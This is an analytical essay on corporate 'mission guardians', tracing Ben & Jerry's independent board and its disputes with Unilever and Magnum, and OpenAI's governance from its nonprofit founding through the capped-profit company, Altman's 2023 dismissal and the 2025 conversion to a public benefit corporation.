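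Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control after selling shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, and potential buyers were interested in the company. Unilever (2000) offered $43.60 a share and valued the deal at $326 million. The company had made an operating profit of $13.5 million on sales of $237 million the year before.

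To win the company, Unilever agreed to an unusual board. Nine of its eleven seats belonged to independent directors, and Unilever filled the other two. The independent directors elected one another and chose their own chair, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of them asked it to. At first they were the company's old directors, but over time their own appointees replaced them. Fried and Reiter describe how the agreements divided control:

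| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Appointment of the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Finance, operations and product quality | Unilever and its chief executive |
| Social mission | The board had primary responsibility and worked with the chief executive |
| Licences and other uses of the trademark | The chief executive, but a majority of the board could block a use that it reasonably judged would damage the brand's essential integrity |
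| Charitable giving | The board |

The independent directors of Ben and Jerry's did not receive a share of Unilever's gains from the brand for serving on the board, and they did not answer to Unilever's shareholders. But they had no employees, and everyone who made the ice cream, signed the contracts or ran the website reported to a chief executive whom Unilever had chosen.

Ben and Jerry's founders said in 2000 that they would have preferred to stay independent but hoped the company would expand its role in society under Unilever. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

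For about twenty years, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disagreements in private. Ben & Jerry's released flavours supporting Barack Obama's presidency and action on climate change, which probably did little harm to a brand known for its politics. A 2008 proposal to close the factory in Waterbury, Vermont, was a harder test. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by their account Unilever kept the factory open. If they are right, the board made Unilever give up a saving for the sake of the mission. However, the account comes from a complaint the directors filed against Unilever in 2022, and it does not include an estimate of the saving.

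### The dispute over sales in occupied territory

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held the licence to make and sell Ben and Jerry's ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in Israeli-occupied territory. Activists began pressing the board to stop these sales around 2014, and in July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to distribution in Israeli settlements. An amended licence then excluded the occupied territory from Zinger's area, but he kept selling there. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so he apparently had little choice.

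On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement included a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Unilever's chief executive for the brand had added this promise against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position. Its chair, Anuradha Mittal, accused Unilever of breaking the 2000 agreement.

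At least six American states with laws against boycotts of Israel, including New York, quickly ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund held $111 million of the company's shares. Zinger sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand and everything else he needed to sell the ice cream permanently, including in the occupied territory.

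The directors sued Unilever the following month, arguing that it had given away a brand they were responsible for protecting. The parties settled in December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of human rights groups, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.

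In November 2024 the directors sued again. They accused Unilever of blocking further donations and stopping four attempts to speak about Israel and Gaza on social media. They later accused it of suppressing criticism of Donald Trump and removing a chief executive of Ben and Jerry's who supported the brand's activism. Unilever denied censoring the brand and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

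### After the separation from Unilever

Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a 19.9% stake. A new nine-year term limit, which counted time already served, forced Mittal and two others off Ben & Jerry's independent board. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported in January that six of the board's eight members had gone. The remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever.

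The company's charitable foundation had already lost its funding from the brand, about $5 million a year, in June 2025. Unilever said the trustees were resisting an audit. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's court filing, *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), Unilever's litigation lawyers arranged the audit in the middle of the lawsuit. The filing also cites the clause in the merger agreement that forbids removing an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors ask for it in writing. A term limit removes directors without such a request, so it could defeat the clause if the courts allow it.

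The foundation joined the lawsuit in March 2026. According to Marrow, in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, the foundation's president accused Magnum of withholding money when earlier commitments became inconvenient. Magnum said it was still committed to funding the foundation and that its changes to the board followed the merger agreement.

In August, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of another. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he held the agreement gave the independent directors and the foundation no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. The board therefore could not enforce its strongest protection, control of its own membership, in the company's name. The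 directors could still challenge the new rules on who may serve, and could sue in their own right for missed payments.

Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors with backgrounds in civil rights and social justice. It also planned to replace the old foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had appointed the directors improperly. The articles let the independent directors elect their colleagues, but after the departures, none remained to do so. In Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*, a spokeswoman said that Magnum had nothing to do with the appointments.

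Ben and Jerry's still takes public political positions. Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026) reports Cohen's complaint that the brand now avoids criticising the Trump administration. It also reports the company's reply, which lists recent posts on immigration enforcement, voting rights and trans rights. The brand had also promoted a new flavour, Razz Up!, with the slogan "Fudge Fascism". However, activism that helps sell ice cream does not need directors to protect it, so a better test of the new directors will be whether they insist on a stand that Magnum expects will lose money.

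### The argument that guardians can do too much

Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument implies that mission guardians will do too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter warn that guardians may instead do too much. They study guardians who choose their own successors and can override investors, and find only three companies that have both such guardians and a sharp conflict between mission and profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

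Fried and Reiter argue that a company can reward managers for profit because it can measure profit, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to society. So nobody can pay guardians according to how well they serve the mission, and investors cannot dismiss them for serving it badly. Such guardians may impose large costs on investors without advancing the mission, or may even set it back. In a summary for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, Fried and Reiter call the combination of harm to investors and harm to the mission "double trouble", and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

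Ben & Jerry's is the main example. Its directors announced that they wanted to end sales in the occupied territory. Until then, the licensee, Zinger, could renew his licence only with Ben & Jerry's consent. A year later, he owned the right to continue those sales for as long as he liked. The directors gave up their bargaining power, and Unilever's investors suffered too.

The harm to the mission is easier to establish than the size of the harm to investors. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement and that its chief executive later left. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the news report they cite for the fall in the share price attributed it to rising commodity prices. The Reuters report they cite on the chief executive's departure linked it to a failed deal with the drugmaker GSK and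 the arrival of an activist investor. When a pension fund sells shares, another investor buys them, so Unilever did not lose New York's $111 million. The dispute clearly led to lawsuits and settlements and took up managers' time, but nobody has separated its effect on the share price from that of other causes.

The harm to the mission also depends on what the directors were trying to achieve. They failed if they wanted to stop the sales, but partly succeeded if they mainly wanted Ben & Jerry's to have no part in them. The product is now Zinger's and does not carry the English trademarks. Fried and Reiter consider a similar possibility, that taking a stand mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

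They also argue that the directors exceeded their authority. The agreement tied the board to the company's "historical social mission", which they describe as sustainability, charity and opposition to certain farming methods, and the articles call the mission nonpartisan. But the same articles commit the company to eliminating "injustices in our local, national and international communities", which a director could sincerely read as covering the West Bank. A purpose this broad gives considerable discretion to whoever interprets it.

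### The case for stronger guardians

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames the structure that left the directors too weak. It argues that a parent that owns all the shares of a purpose-driven subsidiary, and has different motives, can mistreat it. It proposes that the law place duties on such parents, similar to the duties of loyalty and care that directors owe to a company.

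On this view, Unilever harmed the mission by overriding a decision about the trademark, which the agreement had partly entrusted to the board. The directors did not choose permanent sales in the occupied territory. A guardian that Unilever could not override might have ended the sales, but Unilever and its investors would then have borne the full cost of the boycott laws and of leaving Israel.

The two accounts disagree about who was responsible but agree on what happened. The directors could make an announcement, but Unilever controlled the contracts and could stop it from taking effect. The agreement gave the directors enough power to start a dispute but not enough to win it. Giving them less power would have spared Unilever the dispute, while giving them more might have let them achieve their aim.

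Fried discloses a possible conflict of interest, having served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes. He and Reiter acknowledge that their sample is tiny. They count the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in 2023 as a second failure, but two failures among three companies cannot show how often such arrangements fail. A count of failures also leaves out the two decades Ben & Jerry's went without a public break.

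Fried and Reiter expect companies that appoint guardians in future to let investors dismiss them, as a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can. This would reduce the danger that guardians do too much, but Fried and Reiter accept that it would also make them more likely to do too little. They also doubt that one or two companies with guardians would benefit society much, because competitors without guardians could take any profitable opportunity those companies refused.

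### What guardians want

A body without a profit stake can have other interests. Mittal also ran the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Fried and Reiter cite press coverage of a watchdog's complaint about a $104,000 payment to the institute from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, of which she was a trustee. The foundation rejects a series of allegations against her, and she is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. Even if nothing improper happened, she had commitments outside the company. In 2000 Unilever had agreed to a board that could appoint people with such commitments, and Unilever had no say in whom the board chose.

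The leaders of Novo Nordisk's foundation, by contrast, are likely to want the company to grow, because the foundation's grants depend on the company's success and several of the leaders made their careers in companies the foundation owns. Their experience also means that they know the business well, which answers Weiss's objection that outside guardians know too little to notice danger.

Neither arrangement gave a vote to the people it was meant to serve. Patients do not elect the Novo Nordisk Foundation's board, and neither dairy farmers nor Palestinians elected the directors of Ben & Jerry's. Each board chose its own successors and became another holder of power with its own view of the mission. The foundation's power was more secure because it had the votes to appoint Novo Nordisk's directors, while the Ben & Jerry's board had only a contract with Unilever, which came to regret it. The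 contract constrained Unilever but gave it no reason to value the mission for its own sake.

Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reports that Cohen and Greenfield have discussed a different remedy, moving the company into an employee stock-ownership plan, which would give ordinary workers shares. Magnum would have to agree, and it says the brand is not for sale. The plan would end the conflict with a distant parent but give employees a stake in profit. Workers whose savings depended on ice-cream sales might be more reluctant than the old directors to lose a market over a political stand.

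## OpenAI as a nonprofit and a capped-profit company, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could pay investors up to a limit. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later. OpenAI's directors sat at the top of the organisation and no investor had a legal right to overrule them, whereas the directors of Ben & Jerry's had only a contract with a parent company that owned all the shares.

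### Why the founders chose a nonprofit

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. Altman suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit" and whose staff would earn as much as people at a successful start-up. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public mainly through a later lawsuit.

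A month later Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was unclear how to do that, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. The plan removed the residual claim but gave the control rights to only five people.

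The founders gave two reasons for not setting up OpenAI as an ordinary company. Altman said in 2017 that they never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from critics of OpenAI's later restructuring. Musk wrote in April 2016 that they had created OpenAI so that AI's power would be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". Nonprofit status achieves Altman's aim by law, because a nonprofit has no shareholders, but it does little for Musk's, because a nonprofit can also become the only organisation that controls a technology.

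OpenAI was competing for staff before its public launch. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, the founding team's salaries rose from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk told Greg Brockman, a co-founder, to pay whatever was needed to hire the best researchers, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them. Nobody at OpenAI stood to receive a dividend, but the founders wanted to overtake a rival they feared, and the nondistribution constraint does not weaken that motive.

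### The dispute of 2017 over votes

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders believed that progress depended mainly on computing capacity. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led its research, sent Musk a plan to go from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI systems, as soon as possible. He wanted to grow the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020 and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work.

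Donations could not pay for the computing capacity OpenAI thought it needed. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave under $45 million and other donors gave a little over $90 million in total, although its backers had pledged $1 billion. The episode supports the argument that power helps with almost any large aim, because a laboratory with a charitable purpose and no shareholders had concluded that it needed more computing capacity than its rivals, and therefore far more money.

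Musk agreed that a for-profit company was the next step. On 15 September 2017 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as OpenAI's new legal form. The founders disagreed about who would control it. In messages that OpenAI (2024) published, an associate of Musk's reported that Musk would hardly negotiate on owning 50–60% of the shares, and Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI also says he demanded to be chief executive.

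Musk said his control would fade quickly, but the proposed board rules would have let his appointees preserve it. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold the other three seats. The board would then grow to about sixteen, leaving Musk with a quarter of the votes. But nobody could join or leave the board unless all the existing directors but one agreed, so Musk's four appointees, a majority of the initial seven, could have blocked every newcomer by voting together.

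Brockman and Sutskever objected in an email on 20 September. They offered to give up their shares and control, and to make themselves easy to dismiss, if that would keep Musk involved, but they would not accept a structure in which he could become a dictator over AGI if he chose. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI fitted his political goals.

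They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had made them careless. They had thought their own shares were good enough and had not pressed Musk about control. The hope of profit had nearly led two founders to hand him power, whereas people usually worry that profit gives founders a reason to seek power themselves.

Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. He told them to leave or to continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The dispute over control continued even though OpenAI remained a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk soon asked for two more seats on the nonprofit's board and a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time. He then proposed that Tesla absorb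 OpenAI. When they refused, he predicted that OpenAI would fail against Google, and left its board in February 2018.

Profit mattered to the people involved. According to OpenAI, Musk said he had no personal interest in the shares but wanted $80 billion to build a city on Mars. In private notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers quoted these passages as proof of bad faith. OpenAI replied that Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's terms for staying a nonprofit, and that he never accepted them.

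In court, each side selected the evidence that helped it. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had wanted control to pass to his children after his death, while Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The emails are better evidence than the testimony because their writers were negotiating with one another rather than trying to persuade a jury. They show that the founders were all willing to give up the nonprofit form but could not agree on who would have the votes.

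### Two promises about power

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that set out how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In it, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

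The Charter's promise about concentration of power doesn't define how much power is too much. It also covers how people use AI more clearly than how large OpenAI may become. The Charter also says that OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources" and must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AI affects society. A director could therefore support rapid growth while sincerely believing that OpenAI was keeping its promise.

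The promise to stop and assist is more unusual, because it would require OpenAI to stop competing in some circumstances. Under the Charter, OpenAI fulfils its mission if its work helps others to build beneficial AGI. On paper, then, OpenAI does not need to build AGI first, which removes one of its reasons to gather power.

However, OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close to success. The Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements and gives the rival no right to demand help. If three laboratories adopted the same clause and each believed it was the most careful, none would ever have to stop, because the clause would restrain only a laboratory that trusted a competitor more than itself.

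OpenAI's Charter still contained the clause in June 2026. But separate principles that OpenAI published that April do not mention stepping aside for another project, according to an article on Index.vn.

### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a partnership in which investors and staff could hold stakes. OpenAI (2019) said that it would need billions of dollars for computing and skilled people, and that no existing legal structure balanced this need with its mission. Altman later recalled someone telling him that not enough would happen in a nonprofit and too much in a for-profit.

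OpenAI's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. They included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. Staff returns were also capped. Microsoft invested in July 2019, after the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

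The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and only a minority of its directors could hold a stake in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Frazier (2025) points out in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that the operating agreement put the mission and the Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Investors signed this agreement before they put in money, so they had little basis for complaining later if the board put the mission first.

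The table shows how the investor and the nonprofit would divide different amounts of profit in TechCrunch's example of a $10 million stake with a $1 billion cap.

| Profit on the stake | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives | Who receives the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing | Investor |
| $999 million | $999 million | Nothing | Investor |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | Nonprofit |
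| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | Nonprofit |

Once investors' returns reach the cap, all further profit goes to the nonprofit, so the cap changes who gains from growth without reducing the total gain. The nonprofit could spend that money on grants or on more research and computing. The company could also keep the money and reinvest all its profits until it had built AGI, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article in The Economist. In that case, the company's managers would keep control of the money.

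The cap also gave the nonprofit a financial interest in gambling. The cautious plan described above returns $80 for every dollar invested, while the reckless one has a one-in-five chance of returning $600. A cap of $100 makes the investor prefer the cautious plan, but that plan would pay the nonprofit nothing. The reckless plan would give the nonprofit a one-in-five chance of $500, worth $100 on average. Its directors had a duty to the mission and most had no financial stake, so they had good reasons to refuse. But a director who mainly wanted more money for good causes would have favoured the gamble.

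### When the cap was likely to matter

A cap on returns gives an investor less reason to push for growth if he expects to reach the cap. Let *p* be the probability that the return on his stake, before the cap is applied, will exceed the cap. A decision that adds one dollar to that return in every outcome is worth 1 − *p* dollars to him. If *p* is 90%, he gains 10 cents on average and has little reason to hurry the managers. If *p* is 1%, he gains 99 cents, and the cap hardly affects him. Since returns large enough to reach the hundredfold cap are rare, most investors in 2019 would have put *p* close to zero.

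The effect differs for an investor who takes AGI seriously. Suppose he puts in $10 million and expects a 90% chance of nothing, a 9% chance of $200 million and a 1% chance of $10 billion. His stake is worth $118 million on average without a cap, but $28 million if his return is capped at $1 billion. The cap applies in only one case out of a hundred, yet it removes about three-quarters of his expected payout. He therefore has much less reason to fund a rush towards the extreme outcome, though he still wants the company to grow in the ordinary ones.

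OpenAI told investors in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe them. Altman said in 2020 that a successful AGI company might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should own that. The cap on investors' returns addressed this worry, but it did much less to slow the company's growth before it became that rich.

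A cap also has to stay in place until investors reach it. Alex Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked what would prevent OpenAI from raising the cap from 100 times an investment to 1,000 times. By 2023, according to *Non-profit motives*, OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times passes 1,000 times after thirteen years. An investor who had reached his $1 billion limit could receive up to another $200 million a year later. As long as the return on his stake grew by less than 20% a year, he would again gain from every extra dollar. OpenAI later removed the caps when it converted the company, saying that the structure had suited a time when one developer seemed likely to dominate.

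The nonprofit's board also had the right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and OpenAI's licence to Microsoft covered only technology from before that point. This right may have mattered more to Microsoft than any cap, because it let the directors limit what Microsoft would receive in the future. Microsoft therefore had a strong interest in who the directors were.

### The Windfall Clause as an alternative

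A company can also commit by contract to give away part of its future profits without changing its legal form. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. The share donated would rise with the company's annual profits, measured as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of any between 1% and 10%, and 50% of any above 10%.

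In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in profit when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

Under the Windfall Clause, a company keeps at least half of every extra dollar, whereas an investor who has reached OpenAI's cap keeps none. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause to share the wealth from AI while leaving most of the motive for growth in place. One of their requirements is that signatories always have an incentive to earn more profit, since they would otherwise try to evade the clause.

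A company could sign the clause while windfall profits still seemed remote and the promise would cost little. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the present cost at about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060. American courts generally judge a donation by what directors knew when they agreed to it, so shareholders would have trouble challenging the promise once it became expensive. But a company could use accounting methods to keep its reported profits down, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave the design of enforcement to later work. The clause also does not change a company's board, voting rights or managers, so it would not have settled any of the issues that Musk and his co-founders argued about in 2017.

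### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board announced that Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it and had hindered its ability to do its job (OpenAI, 2023). Brockman lost his post as chair. The remaining directors were Sutskever and three independent directors who held no shares in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

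These directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and Microsoft had no seat on the board although it had invested billions of dollars. At the Musk trial in 2026, Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single event, according to Newsday. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's leadership a problem for about a year and had prepared a 52-page document at the board's request. He said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

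When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, it did not name a product it wanted to delay or a deal it wanted to refuse. The dismissal is good evidence about who controlled OpenAI, but this omission makes it weaker evidence about whether the nonprofit would give up growth for its mission.

Within three days, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI laboratory inside Microsoft, which their colleagues could join. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing capacity and had a licence to its technology, so it could rebuild much of OpenAI in-house even though it could not overrule the board.

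OpenAI's staff then wrote to the board, threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. According to a post in Search Engine Journal's running timeline, 701 of 778 employees (90%) signed. Companies trying to hire OpenAI's staff usually had to persuade people one at a time, but Microsoft's offer let nearly all of them leave together.

Many employees also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares to outside investors. Early the next year, the company completed a deal that valued it at $80 billion, according to Entrepreneur. An employee who expected to sell $2 million of shares could have lost most of that if the company had collapsed.

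The number of signatures does not show how many employees signed for the money. Some admired Altman, and others may have thought the board was damaging the mission. The letter also put pressure on employees who were unsure or even agreed with the board. If they expected 700 colleagues to leave, they had reason to sign too, because they would have had little to stay for.

The board lost the support of both people it appointed to replace Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, served as interim chief executive for two days and pressed for his return. Her successor, Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Board members also explored a merger with Anthropic, which Sutskever confirmed in testimony, according to Arise News. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was willing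 to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing. But Sutskever was not enthusiastic, and the merger did not happen.

Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal and voted to reinstate Altman, who returned five days after losing his job. Of the four directors who had remained after the dismissal, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats and D'Angelo stayed.

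### Whether the form or the board failed

The board's defeat may reflect OpenAI's need for money as well as its legal form. OpenAI had the board its designers wanted, with a duty to the mission, full legal control and a majority of members with no stake in profit. That board lost within a week to people who had no votes. The capped-profit company had helped to create this opposition by raising money from Microsoft and giving staff shares like those of a start-up, so both had much to lose and could go elsewhere. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had prevailed partly because its company needed no new money and other investors also wanted better sales. OpenAI, however, needed billions of dollars for computing, and its investors wanted Altman back.

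There is also a good case that the board had real power and used it badly. Its brief public accusation against Altman gave no examples. Nadella testified that he never got clarity about the alleged lack of candour and described the directors' conduct as "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever had long discussed removing Altman with Murati, but once the board made her chief executive, she worked for Altman's return. The directors could not satisfy her even with a 52-page document. They might have kept more support if they had explained their decision and secured the agreement of a successor and of Microsoft beforehand.

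On this view, the legal structure worked as the founders had designed it. The directors fired Altman, and no court, investor or employee could force them to resign. They agreed to go, but they could have stayed and let the staff leave. That would have been consistent with the Charter, which did not require OpenAI to be the one to build AGI.

But refusing would have been a poor choice even for directors who cared only about the mission. Most of the researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, which has shareholders, no cap on profits and no promise to step aside for a safer rival. The founders had created OpenAI to prevent a company like that from controlling AGI. A threat to let OpenAI collapse would have given the directors little bargaining power, because a collapse would have hurt the mission as well as the investors.

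Better preparation might therefore have changed the outcome, though nobody can tell, since a board has dismissed OpenAI's chief executive only once. The board would still have depended on Microsoft and the staff. The directors' mistakes help to explain why so many people turned against them so quickly. Because OpenAI needed capital and scarce researchers, this opposition could reverse a decision that was legally the board's alone.

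The rule barring most directors from holding a stake may have had some effect on incentives. The three independent directors had no shares to lose, and they acted against the financial interests of investors and staff, though having no stake did not help them prevail. However, Sutskever also helped to dismiss Altman, even though he owned a stake in the company that was worth about $7 billion by 2026, according to CTech.

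Altman's return did not change OpenAI's legal form. The nonprofit still controlled the company, and its directors could still dismiss the chief executive. But any future director who considered doing so would know that most of the staff had been ready to leave with Altman.

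## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation, 2024 to 2026

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group, whose investors own ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept the right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI had first planned to end that right but changed course under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

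### The investors' condition

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024. In Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, explains that the investment would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional company without profit caps. A company that spends more than it earns can repay a debt only by finding new investors, who would know that it had not met the previous investors' condition.

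In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would meet the condition. A PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of critics including a former OpenAI employee, uses press reports to put the nonprofit's proposed stake at roughly 9–19% of the company. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder.

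The order of events suggests that OpenAI's need for capital changed its legal form, whereas people who design such forms usually hope the form will shape the need for capital. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, founders want to abandon nonprofit status once expected profits have grown large. OpenAI was spending heavily, but investors expected enormous profits later, which made the caps on their returns matter more to them.

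OpenAI was valued at $157 billion in October 2024. Two years later it was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a Turkish news report, NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). That is about eight times as much, so an investor who had bought in at the 2024 valuation with a cap of ten times his money would already have been close to his limit, leaving aside the effect of new shares. OpenAI has not disclosed its later caps, so ten is only an illustration. Investors will tolerate a cap more readily while it seems remote, and a company that still needs their money when the cap comes near is in a weak position to insist on it.

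OpenAI's leaders may also have welcomed the condition. Brockman and Sutskever had wanted a for-profit company in 2017, and an investor's demand gives managers a good reason to do what they already prefer. Ebrahim reports that SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring.

### The reversal of May 2025

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the conversion on 9 October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated it separately. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

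In April 2025 Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged both attorneys general to stop the plan. It argued that OpenAI's articles dedicate it to humanity's benefit and not to "the private gain of any person", so the nonprofit had no legal power to give up control. The change would also have left the attorneys general with little power to protect the public, because they supervise charities and not ordinary companies.

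OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit's board had decided this after serious deliberation and consultation with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The office of Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The two accounts are compatible, but OpenAI had little choice about listening to the attorneys general, because its investors were waiting for a conversion that either of them could have challenged in court.

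The directors may also have kept the nonprofit in control to prevent a takeover. The November statement by Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a bid from Musk. If the nonprofit alone appoints the directors, a bidder cannot buy the right to replace them.

The coalition still objected to the revised plan. In a second letter, Not For Private Gain argued that a PBC's directors would no longer have to put the mission first unless the company added such a duty to its charter. The old company's operating agreement had included that duty. Over the following months the attorneys general secured this duty, but only for decisions on safety and security.

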